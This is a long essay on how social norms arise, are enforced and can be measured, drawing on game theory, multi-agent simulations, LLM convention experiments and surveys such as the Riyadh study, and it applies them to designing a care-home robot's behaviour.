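In the corridor, both people want to match, but many norms apply to situations where each person would gain by breaking them. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the example of two soldiers operating mortars at separate posts under attack. If both stay, they can probably hold off the enemy. If both run, the enemy captures them. If only one stays, he probably dies, but he gives the other time to escape. Each is safer running whatever the other does, so both run, although both would prefer that both stay. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ullmann-Margalit argued that such situations generate norms, in this case of military honour or discipline, because the people in them need something that binds them both. A norm's usefulness doesn't explain how it came about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points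 out.

The encyclopedia describes conventions as equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Two people who both bow are in equilibrium, but two soldiers who both stay at their posts are not. Bicchieri's answer, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, is that a social norm changes the game. People who have the right expectations about others, and who care about the norm, no longer rank the outcomes by material gain alone. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate her formula for a person i:

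U_i(s) = π_i(s) − k_i × max max { π_m(N_j(s_−j), s_−j) − π_m(s), 0 }

Here s is the combination of everyone's choices, and π_i(s) is person i's material payoff. The person who breaks the norm is j, and N_j(s_−j) is what the norm requires of j given the others' choices. The expression in braces is what another person, m, loses because j did something else. The first "max" runs over the situations in which the norm applies to j, and the second picks out the person who loses most. The number k_i, which is zero or more, measures how much person i cares about the norm. With only two people, the formula subtracts k_i times the victim's loss from each person i's material payoff.

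For example, two residents who share a kitchenette can each wash up after cooking or leave the dishes. Under the norm, each should wash up if the other does, but there is no rule for what to do if the other doesn't.

| What they do | Material payoffs (hers, his) | With the norm, if k = 1 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both wash up | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only he washes up | 3, 0 | 1, −2 |
| Only she washes up | 0, 3 | −2, 1 |
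| Neither washes up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the norm, this is a prisoner's dilemma. She gains by leaving her dishes whether he washes up (3 rather than 2) or not (1 rather than 0). With the norm, if she leaves them while he washes up, he loses the 2 points he would otherwise have had, so her 3 becomes 3 − 1 × 2 = 1. He cares about the norm too, so the formula also subtracts 2 from his payoff of 0, which one could read as resentment. She now does best to wash up if he does and to leave the dishes if he doesn't. The game has two equilibria, like the greeting, so the residents again have to predict each other.

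The norm works only if both people care enough and are confident enough that the other will wash up. If k is below one half, she still gains by leaving her dishes unwashed. If k is 1, she does better by washing up only if she thinks the chance that he will too is above three in four. If k is 2, the chance need only be above five in eight. Now suppose that every human has k = 1 and has kept to the norm so far, but people cannot tell in advance whom they will share with. Machines that use the kitchenette and never clean up would undo the norm once they accounted for more than a quarter of the sharing, because the chance of sharing with someone who washes up would then be below three in four.

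What people do can also depend on what others can see. In an experiment the encyclopedia describes, Bicchieri and Alex Chavez (2010) had one participant propose how to divide $10 with another. The proposer could choose an even split, an $8 to $2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants thought that most others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other person would know they had used it. When the other person could not tell whether the coin or the proposer had produced an uneven split, the most common choice was to take the $8. Bicchieri's formula has no term for whether the other person can tell, so explaining this result also requires another part of her account, the belief that others may punish.

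### Who punishes, and for what

Telling off a neighbour about the dishes is unpleasant, and everyone who uses the kitchenette benefits if somebody else does it, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that further norms require people to punish violations, but according to the encyclopedia this leaves the same problem, because somebody would have to enforce those norms too. Rules about enforcement do exist, however. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls them metanorms and notes that they differ substantially between societies, so newcomers must have some way to learn them.

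In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast treat punishment as a coordination problem. They imagine a seller who might cheat either of two buyers. Only a boycott by both would hurt him enough to keep him honest. But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. If one of them boycotts the seller over a late delivery that the other considers normal, she loses a supplier and the seller barely notices. The buyers need a shared way to classify acts as wrongful or acceptable. If each expects the other to use it, each can expect the other to join a boycott, and the seller can predict how both will respond.

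This doesn't require a police force. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) mentions medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but enforcement was private and voluntary. The television in the lounge works similarly on a small scale. If one resident frowns at the person holding the remote control, that resident may just look bad-tempered, but if six frown at once, the person learns that there is a rule.

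A shared classification can cover acts that hurt nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the ethnography of the Awá, a hunting people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A machine that learned only the steps that help an arrow fly would leave out much of this. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village.

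### What arbitrary rules are good for

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors count the rule about feathers as a silly rule, although they stress that such rules are not silly to the people who follow them. To people who follow the feather rule, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors. But meaning alone doesn't explain why so many groups spend time and effort on such rules. The paper proposes that silly rules provide information about whether people enforce rules at all.

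The paper tests this in a simulation. In each encounter, an outsider can break one of a group's rules in the presence of two agents from the group, a potential victim and a bystander. Some agents always punish violations and others never do, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every encounter by signalling that they punish. Agents know the rules but not how many punishers there are, and before each encounter they can leave the group for good and receive nothing from then on. With 60% punishers, a victim gains an average of 0.2 points from an important encounter, so staying is worthwhile if the loss from signalling is small.

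Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. When the agents began with a confident and correct estimate of the share of punishers, silly rules only made the agents worse off, and groups with many such rules shrank and collapsed more often. The researchers then kept the average estimate at 60% but made the agents much less certain of it, as if they had seen two bystanders rather than fifty. An uncertain agent that meets a single non-punisher lowers its estimate from 60% to 40% and has reason to consider leaving, while a confident agent would lower its estimate only to 59%.

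Silly rules helped these uncertain agents as long as signalling was only a small burden. In groups where nine encounters in ten concerned a silly rule, agents saw about ten times as many bystanders as they would have under important rules alone, and they risked almost nothing in the additional encounters. About 75% of these groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. When the researchers also cut the true share of punishers to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which the paper also counts as an advantage.

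A newcomer to the care home is in much the same position as the uncertain agents. She wants to know whether people here respect each other's property, without having her purse stolen to find out. If she sees three residents correct a man who joined the snack queue at the wrong end, she learns that people here notice violations and speak up. Applying this to theft depends on the assumption that people who enforce the queue would also act against stealing. The simulation assumes this, because its punishers punish every violation. It also assumes that encounters under silly rules are additional to those under important rules and never take time away from them.

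Köster and colleagues asked whether agents that start with no knowledge, not even of how to punish, would also benefit. Their agents learn by trial and error to collect berries in a small grid world. There are 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after eating it, an agent gets only 1 point per berry. This delay makes it very hard to work out which berry caused the drop. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the target.

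The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboo. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Anyone who hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect. The two taboos looked the same to the agents until they had learned which berry was poisonous.

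The taboo on the poisonous berry helped because agents learned to avoid the berry from the immediate punishment, without having to understand the poison's delayed effect. Adding the pointless taboo made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and it improved their results in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had expected this because agents must learn to aim at and hit a violator before any taboo can work, and a second taboo gives them more practice. The team published a later version in 2022 as *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*.

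Arbitrary rules help in different ways in the two models. In one they give people information about others, and in the other they give practice at enforcement. Neither model explains where rules come from, since the researchers supplied them, and in the berry game they also supplied the profit from punishing. The models show that arbitrary rules can help a group under certain conditions, but not that actual dress codes or snack queues exist because of these benefits. They therefore give only limited support to Wynn and colleagues' claim that such norms play an important role in stabilizing social order.

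### Conventions among language models

Unlike the berry agents, which had to learn everything from scratch, language models have already absorbed a great deal of writing about how people behave. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of these models form conventions without anyone in charge. They paired copies of a model at random and asked each copy to pick a name from a list, usually of single letters. Both copies gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw what the other had picked. They told each copy to collect as many points as it could. Each copy remembered only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger population.

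Populations of 24 to 200 copies of a language model settled on a single name. The result held for four models from 2023 and 2024, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Anthropic. It supports Lewis's idea that precedent can sustain a convention, but the models formed theirs without the common knowledge he required, since they had no information that there was a population.

Whole populations also settled on some names much more often than others, even where single copies had shown no preference at the start. The preference must therefore have come from how the copies reacted to each other's choices. A company that tests one copy of its model and finds it neutral about forms of address could still see a thousand copies drift towards one form. In further runs, a minority of copies that refused to change their choice could overturn a name the population had already settled on.

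### Pattern completion as a rival explanation

The models in that experiment had a score to maximize, but no training had rewarded them for winning the game. They read a description of the situation and continued the text. A group led by Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind thinks that people do something similar. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops it into an argument against game-theoretic accounts. Leibo and Raphael Köster also worked on the berry experiments, so some of the people making this challenge have built reward-based models themselves.

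According to the theory, a person chooses an action by predicting what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word, without needing a numerical value for each option. For example, Alice might see an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. A memory that apples are forbidden would affect her choices more strongly and in many more situations.

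The 2026 paper contrasts two series of questions that a person might answer before acting. In the rational series, the person asks what the options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. In the other series, which is more important according to the theory, the person asks "What kind of situation is this?", then "What kind of person am I?", and finally "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People can learn to use the rational series too, in situations where their culture considers it appropriate.

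Leibo and colleagues define conventions, sanctions and norms without referring to payoffs. Following Millikan, they define a convention by the effect of precedent. If a resident's memories of people bowing were replaced with memories of people shaking hands, she would become more likely to offer her hand. A sanction is a sign of approval or disapproval that changes which action seems likely to come next, including for people who only hear about it. Telling a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully changes the friend's idea of what prime ministers may do, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister, who will never know. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared among strangers, encourages it.

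The theory assumes that adults who share a language and culture would complete most everyday situations in nearly the same way. A resident can therefore predict what her neighbour will do by asking herself what one does in this corridor, without thinking about what he believes she believes.

Leibo and colleagues object mainly that game-theoretic accounts require the theorist to supply the payoffs from outside, usually with little evidence, and that small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. The greeting example has this problem. Swapping the values of the bow and the handshake moved the threshold from a third of encounters to two-thirds, and nobody has measured what a handshake is worth. In the rival theory, people acquire their tastes from the society they grow up in. The theory also fits the observation that most norm-following is quick and automatic. People lower their voices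 indoors without thinking, and often can't explain a rule that they enforce. Cecilia Heyes suggests in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much enforcement may be simpler still. On her account, familiar behaviour makes people feel good and surprises make them uneasy, so they are friendlier to those who do the usual thing.

In 2006 Bicchieri answered the point about automatic behaviour. She agrees that people mostly follow norms without deliberating, and calls her account a rational reconstruction rather than a description of what they think. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may show only when something goes wrong. A man who always tells the truth may never have considered why, but if he lived among people who systematically lie, he might discover that his honesty had depended on other people being honest. Economists have also put identity into their formulas. In a model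 by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, a person's choice is a weighted average of what she would privately prefer and what her social category prescribes. A carer might prefer to spend two minutes greeting a resident when good carers are supposed to spend six. If she gives the prescription a weight of 0.75, she will spend five. Leibo and colleagues could object that the 0.75 is another number supplied from outside.

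The coin-toss experiment is awkward for a theory without payoffs, because proposers took the $8 when they could do so undetected. Leibo and colleagues do not deny that incentives affect people, but they hold that pattern completion can account for every such effect. For instance, people may have learned what someone does when they can take money without being found out. This answer makes the theory hard to refute. It also weakens the claim that the theory is simpler, since a network trained on an enormous record of human behaviour has absorbed the effects of people's incentives. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it explains less about how culture began.

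The accounts lead to different predictions in some cases. If robots slowly became more common in the corridor, Lewis's residents would keep bowing until the share of handshakes passed a threshold that depends on the payoffs, and then switch. Leibo's residents would gradually become more likely to offer a hand as precedents accumulated. Doubling the benefit of a handshake should affect Lewis's residents at once, but Leibo's only if they have learned to respond to that sort of benefit. Until someone tests these predictions, payoff models are better for working out when a norm would collapse, while pattern completion explains more believably how people follow one day to day.

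### Consequences for a machine rule

People also use machines' behaviour to predict each other. On the game-theoretic account, the builder of a greeting robot should therefore consider how many greetings the robots will take part in, as well as whether one robot's greeting is acceptable. If a fleet of robots offers handshakes where people usually bow, people may stop bowing, whereas a single robot doing so is a curiosity. Making the rule public also helps, since people can adjust to a robot more easily if they know what it will do and know that their neighbours know.

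The work on silly rules describes two mistakes a machine could make when learning rules from observation. A machine that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones may expect both to vary equally from place to place, but important rules tend to change only for a reason, while dress codes can change without one. It may also give them equal weight when it can't follow them all. If a robot has to cut through the snack queue to reach a resident who has fallen, it should know that helping the resident matters more than respecting the queue.

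On an ordinary day the robot should probably keep its place in the queue, and not only out of politeness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how well their group enforces its rules, and whether machines that enforce silly rules might make those rules more rigid and change their meaning. Both questions were open when they wrote. If a robot obeys because its makers gave it no choice, the residents can't infer from its obedience whether the person next to them would object to a theft.

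If people complete patterns, builders can rely more on examples and on a description of a robot's role. Leibo and colleagues recall an older problem in AI safety, in which a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone. Researchers once expected to have to write this common sense into a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's actions during training. A robot that runs on a language model can already make this distinction, and its builders can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. It is more likely to fail by straying from its assigned role.

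The difficulty may be that the machine's role is new. A nurse who asks what someone like her does in this situation can draw on generations of nurses. A care robot has few precedents for what to do when a resident starts to cry or two others ask it to settle an argument, and much of what a language model has read about robots is fiction. If the robot borrows the nurse's role, it may take the crying resident's hand, which people expect from a nurse but may not want from a machine. Its builders would have to ask the residents whether they want this.

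## Finding out what a community expects

Before builders can find out whether residents would let a robot take their hand, they have to decide whom to ask and about what situation. The people to ask are the reference network, those whose reactions matter for the act in question. For greetings in the corridor, this includes staff and regular visitors as well as residents.

An engineer's own idea of life in a care home is a poor guide to which acts to ask about. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) describes how researchers in the older study avoided this problem. They had students keep a detailed diary for a day and took 15 everyday acts from the diaries, including talking, eating, mumbling and belching. Residents and staff could keep the same kind of diary.

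Researchers need to describe the situation as carefully as the act when they ask what a community expects. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects about 155,000 judgements about everyday conduct. In one of its examples, it is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and usually fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. So researchers can't work out the norm for a situation by combining the norms for its parts. Builders would learn more by asking whether a robot may take the hand of a resident who is crying in the lounge while others look on than by asking the broader question of whether it may touch residents.

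### Three separate questions

Researchers then need to ask each person three things about the act:

1. What do you think is right?
2. What do others here do?
3. What do others here think is right?

The second question measures empirical expectations and the third measures normative expectations. The first measures private opinion, which Bicchieri's conditions leave out, but researchers need it to check the answers to the third. If residents guess how many of their neighbours would object to something, researchers can compare the guesses with the number who do object. They can check the answers to the second question by watching what people do.

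A loosely worded question mixes up how often something happens with whether anyone minds it. For example, "Is it normal here for staff to use first names?" could be about either. The answers should also be anonymous, since a resident who thinks she alone dislikes a custom probably won't say so in front of the others.

Even clear answers to all three questions don't show that people follow a rule because of what they expect from each other. To find that out, researchers have to change the expectations and see whether behaviour changes too.

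### What Saudi husbands believed about each other

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. The men came to a hotel in October 2017 in sessions of about 30, each drawn from one part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the other 29 in his session. Each man said anonymously, on his own phone, whether he agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home". He then guessed how many of the others in the session agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

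Across the sessions, 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low for their own session. The study is the leading modern example of pluralistic ignorance, although it doesn't quite fit the definition, because the average man in the hotel still thought that a majority agreed with him. The men who had not heard the true figure put support below half, at 44%, only when the researchers asked them months later about the neighbourhood in general.

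The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men how the others in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had seen the answers, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The share rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated support, and did not change significantly among those who had. The sample was too small to establish that these two groups responded differently.

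Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Of those who had seen the figures, 16% reported that their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The shares reporting that their wives had interviewed for one were 6% and 1%. Slightly more of the wives had such a job, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Telling women how many men in a national survey had supported women working raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

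Bursztyn and colleagues used the national survey of about 1,500 married men to test whether the men had simply given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some men received a list of three statements about the labour market, and others received the same list with the statement about women added. They reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied 80% support for the statement about women, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

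The most likely reason for the mistake is that men seldom talked about the subject. In a further survey of 703 men, those who very rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by only 4. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the mistake could also cause the silence, because a man who expects disapproval may avoid the subject.

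A machine that had learned from behaviour would have wrongly concluded that most of these men disapproved of women working outside the home, because only 4% of those in the national survey had a wife who did. But agreement that women should be allowed to work doesn't show everything people think about it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University that largely replicated the underestimation, but three questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns. Builders who ask only the general question may therefore write a rule that goes wrong in particular cases.

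### Paying people to match each other

When asked what others believe, people have little reason to think hard about it, and some will just repeat their own opinion. The economists Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, solve this with a payment. Participants read about a choice that somebody faces and rate each option on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers later pick one option at random and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session. They left out a neutral rating because participants might have converged on the middle instead of thinking about the norm.

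The payment gives people a reason to set their own opinion aside. Suppose a resident thinks it very appropriate for a robot to use her first name, but sees a 60% chance that the most common rating will be "somewhat inappropriate" and only a 10% chance that it will be "very appropriate". If the prize is €5, she earns 50 cents on average by reporting her own view and €3 by reporting the rating she expects from the others. The others face the same problem, so everyone needs a focal point, and the local norm is the most obvious one they share. Krupka and Weber note that this works only if people broadly agree about what is appropriate and rely on that agreement when they try to match each other's ratings.

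They tried the method on two versions of an experiment in which one person decides how to divide $10. In the standard version, the decider starts with all of it and can give some away. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5 and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions. They had 199 people rate the options in one version or the other, then converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

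| Final division (decider, other) | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave things as they are | 0.93 |

Ending up with $6 is mildly appropriate for someone who gave away $4 and mildly inappropriate for someone who took $1. A machine that judged only outcomes would miss this difference.

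To predict what people do, Krupka and Weber put the ratings into a simple formula:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here u(a) is how attractive the act a is to the decider, π(a) is the money it brings, V is the value the decider places on that money, and N(a) is the act's rating. The number γ measures how much the decider cares about acting appropriately. In several experiments, people behaved as if acting appropriately rather than inappropriately was worth about $5 to them. Leibo and colleagues' complaint that theorists supply the payoffs from outside is weaker here, because one set of people provides the ratings and those ratings are used to predict how a different set behaves.

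*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and people with no stake in the division. It found that the norms were stable across the three groups, although people with something to gain might be expected to rate acts in their own favour.

The method's one serious limitation for builders is that it rewards shared beliefs even when they are false. If every resident wrongly thought that the others objected to first names, they would all rate first names as inappropriate, match each other and collect the prize. Researchers would then have accurately measured what residents expect from each other, but they would need the first question to discover that these expectations were based on a mistake.

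### First names from a robot: an invented example

Suppose a home with 100 residents is about to get a robot, and the manager wants to know how the robot should address people. Researchers ask every resident the three questions. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Question | What the residents answer | Rule that follows from this answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| What do you think is right? | 70 accept first names from the robot and 30 do not | Use first names |
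| What do others here do? | Almost all report that staff use first names in residents' own rooms and surnames in the lounge | Use first names in private and surnames in the lounge |
| What do others here think is right? | Most guess that only 40 of the 100 accept first names from the robot | Use surnames everywhere |

Each rule follows from a correct measurement. The first would bother the 30 residents who object, and probably some of the others. A woman who doesn't mind being called Anna may still be embarrassed when the robot says it in front of people she thinks find it disrespectful. The second copies the staff, but the residents have known some of the staff for years and may not allow a machine the same familiarity. The third avoids embarrassment, but it treats as a norm something that depends on residents underestimating by 30 how many of them accept first names.

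If the manager announced the result at dinner, it would become common knowledge. The guesses would probably rise, as they did in Riyadh. The researchers could repeat the third question a few weeks later to see whether surnames were still the safer choice in the lounge.

The first question also covered only whether residents accept first names. The 70 who do may prefer something else, and nobody asked about surnames. If 95 residents would accept a surname, it is the safer way to begin, even though most would accept a first name. After that, the robot can ask each resident what she would like to be called and remember the answer. This works for names because the robot can address each person differently, but it would not work for the volume of the lounge television, which has to be the same for everyone in the room.

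### A survey of everyday norms in 90 societies

Builders of a robot that will work in many countries can't question every community beforehand, so they may start from a larger survey. The largest of this kind so far is reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In it, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and crying, in 10 situations, such as a library, a bus and a funeral, on a scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". Participants gave their own ratings rather than guessing how others would rate the behaviours, so the averages come closer to answering the first of the three questions than the third.

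People around the world gave similar answers, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed on what was wrong with an act. They mostly considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema senseless. Whether they found something vulgar depended almost entirely on the behaviour, while the situation had much more influence on whether it seemed inconsiderate or senseless.

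The remaining differences between societies were related to how people weighed different kinds of wrong. Participants also had to choose between wrongs, such as causing someone pain or being disloyal to one's family. In societies that cared more about harm to individuals than about loyalty, authority and purity, people were more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The priority given to harm was highest in Sweden and lowest in Ethiopia.

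Eriksson and colleagues relate this to an older distinction between tight and loose cultures, which the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues studied in 33 nations in a 2011 article. The John Templeton Foundation's *We're Getting More Tolerant* describes tight cultures as having strong norms and little tolerance for deviant behaviour, and loose cultures as having weaker norms and more tolerance. Pakistan and Malaysia were among the tightest in Gelfand's study, and Ukraine and Estonia among the loosest. Her team found that tight nations had more often faced threats such as wars, food shortages and disease. The 2025 survey complicates the distinction, since a society that is relaxed about swearing may be strict about noise in the library.

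Tightness could help builders decide how cautious a robot should be before it knows the local rules. In a tight culture more people are likely to object to a mistake, so the robot should probably ask more and improvise less. But builders can't tell from tightness which acts are mistakes. It is also a national average of how strongly people hold to their norms, so a care home in a tight country may be more relaxed than one in a loose country.

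### Watching, and breaking rules on purpose

People often can't describe the norms they follow, so researchers also need to watch what they do. Behaviour is usually a fair guide to those norms. In the survey of 90 societies, the acts that people perceived as common were mostly ones they also rated as appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. But a correlation this strong still allows exceptions like the one in Riyadh, where what people did was a poor guide to what they approved of.

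Sanctions are more informative than behaviour alone, but they are harder to observe. A rule that nobody breaks produces no sanctions. People may also express disapproval out of sight. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues found in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) that people consider gossip a more appropriate response to a violation in countries where they consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate. A camera in the lounge would record a frown, but not what two residents said in the garden afterwards about the robot.

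In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a way to make hidden rules visible. He had his students behave at home as if they were lodgers. For between fifteen minutes and an hour, they were polite and formal, and spoke only when spoken to. In about four-fifths of the cases, their families were bewildered or upset. Parents asked whether the student was ill or angry, and one mother wanted to know why her child was suddenly asking permission to take a snack from the fridge. Few families would have thought to include a rule against asking such permission in a list of their rules.

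An experimenter who breaks a norm deliberately knows which act was different, so the reaction is easier to interpret than a spontaneous sanction. But breaches upset people, and a care home resident with dementia may be unable to consent beforehand or understand the explanation afterwards. Residents also have good reason to distrust a robot that breaks rules on purpose, and they may be reacting to the machine rather than to the act. In a care home it would be better to describe the breach, or have staff act it out for residents who have agreed to watch, and ask what people think.

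### Collections of written judgements

Before language models could answer such questions directly, AI researchers tried to collect norms in advance. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues took about 104,000 short descriptions of everyday situations from an advice column, a collection of simple stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid workers in the United States, most of them white, wrote some 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, such as rules about making noise early in the morning. They also labelled each rule in several ways, including by how many people they thought would agree with it.

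For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a behaviour and asking people for situations in which it would be expected, okay or unexpected. GPT-3 suggested the roles and behaviours for 129 settings, such as a restaurant or a bus. Workers in the United States, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then described the situations by choosing conditions from drop-down menus or writing their own. The researchers screened and trained the workers carefully and paid them a median of $30 an hour.

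Even so, when other people checked a sample of the entries, a majority of checkers considered only about half fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace such disagreements to differences in what the workers knew and believed. For instance, one worker seems to have known that people honour their ancestors on Cambodian New Year and marked this as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. NormBank lets workers specify a country, but the entry then contains what an American worker thinks people there expect.

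NormBank's labels also mix two of the three questions. It labels a behaviour "expected" if people have a duty to do it or are very likely to do it. If visitors are "expected" to bring flowers, a reader can't tell whether most visitors bring them or whether it is wrong not to.

Researchers used collections like Social Chemistry to train systems to rate the acceptability of any act a user typed in. The best known was Delphi, released in 2021. Ziems and colleagues criticised such systems for assuming the most typical situation. Delphi rated yelling as inappropriate, for example, although it is acceptable on a roller coaster. General-purpose language models have since taken over most of this work, because they learned from far more text and can take a description of the situation into account. The collections are now more useful for testing models than for training them. Language models did not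 solve the problem of whose judgements a system reflects, and they make those people harder to identify. Ziems and colleagues surveyed their workers' political leanings and moral views and published the results, but nobody can do the same for the people whose writing trained a language model.

### Signs of a bad measurement

In the invented home, 70 of the 100 residents accept first names. If researchers had asked ten randomly chosen residents instead of all 100, there would have been about a one in seven chance of finding no majority for first names. With 30 residents, that chance falls below one in a hundred. But a larger sample doesn't help if it is drawn from the residents who are easiest to interview, who sit in the lounge and like to talk. The robot will also meet people who are deaf, confused or rarely out of bed.

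Large surveys have the same weakness. In the 90-society survey, the average participant was 27 years old and more than half were students. Eriksson and colleagues found that students and non-students had almost the same moral views, but their sample contains few people who might live in a care home. An average of 54 people rated each combination of behaviour and situation in each society, but some combinations had only one rater.

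Missing answers can also mislead. Local ethics committees required the survey in Saudi Arabia to leave out kissing, and the one in Kuwait to leave out kissing and flirting. Such gaps are probably where the norms are strict, so a machine that treats a missing entry as permission would make its worst mistakes there.

National averages hide disagreement. If half of a country rates using first names at +2 and the other half at −2, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared much. A robot that relied on it would offend half of the people it met. Researchers should therefore report the spread of answers as well as the average, and check whether answers differ by age, religion or region. A national figure is also a poor guide to the views within a person's reference network. A Saudi husband who hears that 82% of men support women working may still worry about what his own brothers think.

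Finally, the data may be out of date. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with ratings that Gelfand's team collected in 22 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003. Most norms had barely changed, but crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, and listening to music on headphones in nearly all. In most, people had become stricter about flirting and arguing. Other changes are faster. The share of Saudi women in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2017, when it was about 18%, so the beliefs that men in that Riyadh hotel held about each other may no longer be common. Many care home residents stay for only two or three years, so a survey done before the robot arrived may soon describe people who no longer live there.

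## Using religious and cultural texts and community leaders

A survey shows what residents of the care home expect on an ordinary day, but few of them could tell the builders what staff should do when a Muslim resident dies in the night, or whether a resident with diabetes has to keep the Ramadan fast. Scholars have written about such questions for centuries, and imams, rabbis and priests answer them every week. Builders can learn from these texts and leaders, but can also be misled by them about what people in a particular home do and want.

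### What texts offer and what they lack

Because the wording of a text is stable, two engineers who disagree about a rule can look up the same passage, and a resident who objects to the robot's advice can see where it came from. If she recognises the text's authority, she may also accept a rule from it that she would not accept from an engineer.

Many texts give reasons as well as rules. The Quran's verses on Ramadan let sick people and travellers make up missed fasts later, and explain that God wants ease for people rather than hardship. A robot can use that reason to guess that the exemption may also cover a resident who has to take her tablets with food.

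But the verses don't specify how sick someone has to be, so she still needs a scholar's interpretation, and probably a doctor's opinion. Traditions also interpret the same words differently. Catholics baptize infants and Baptists do not, although both read the same Gospels. Practice can also differ greatly from the text. Pope Paul VI confirmed the Catholic Church's ban on contraception in 1968, yet surveys have found for decades that most Catholic women in the United States have used it.

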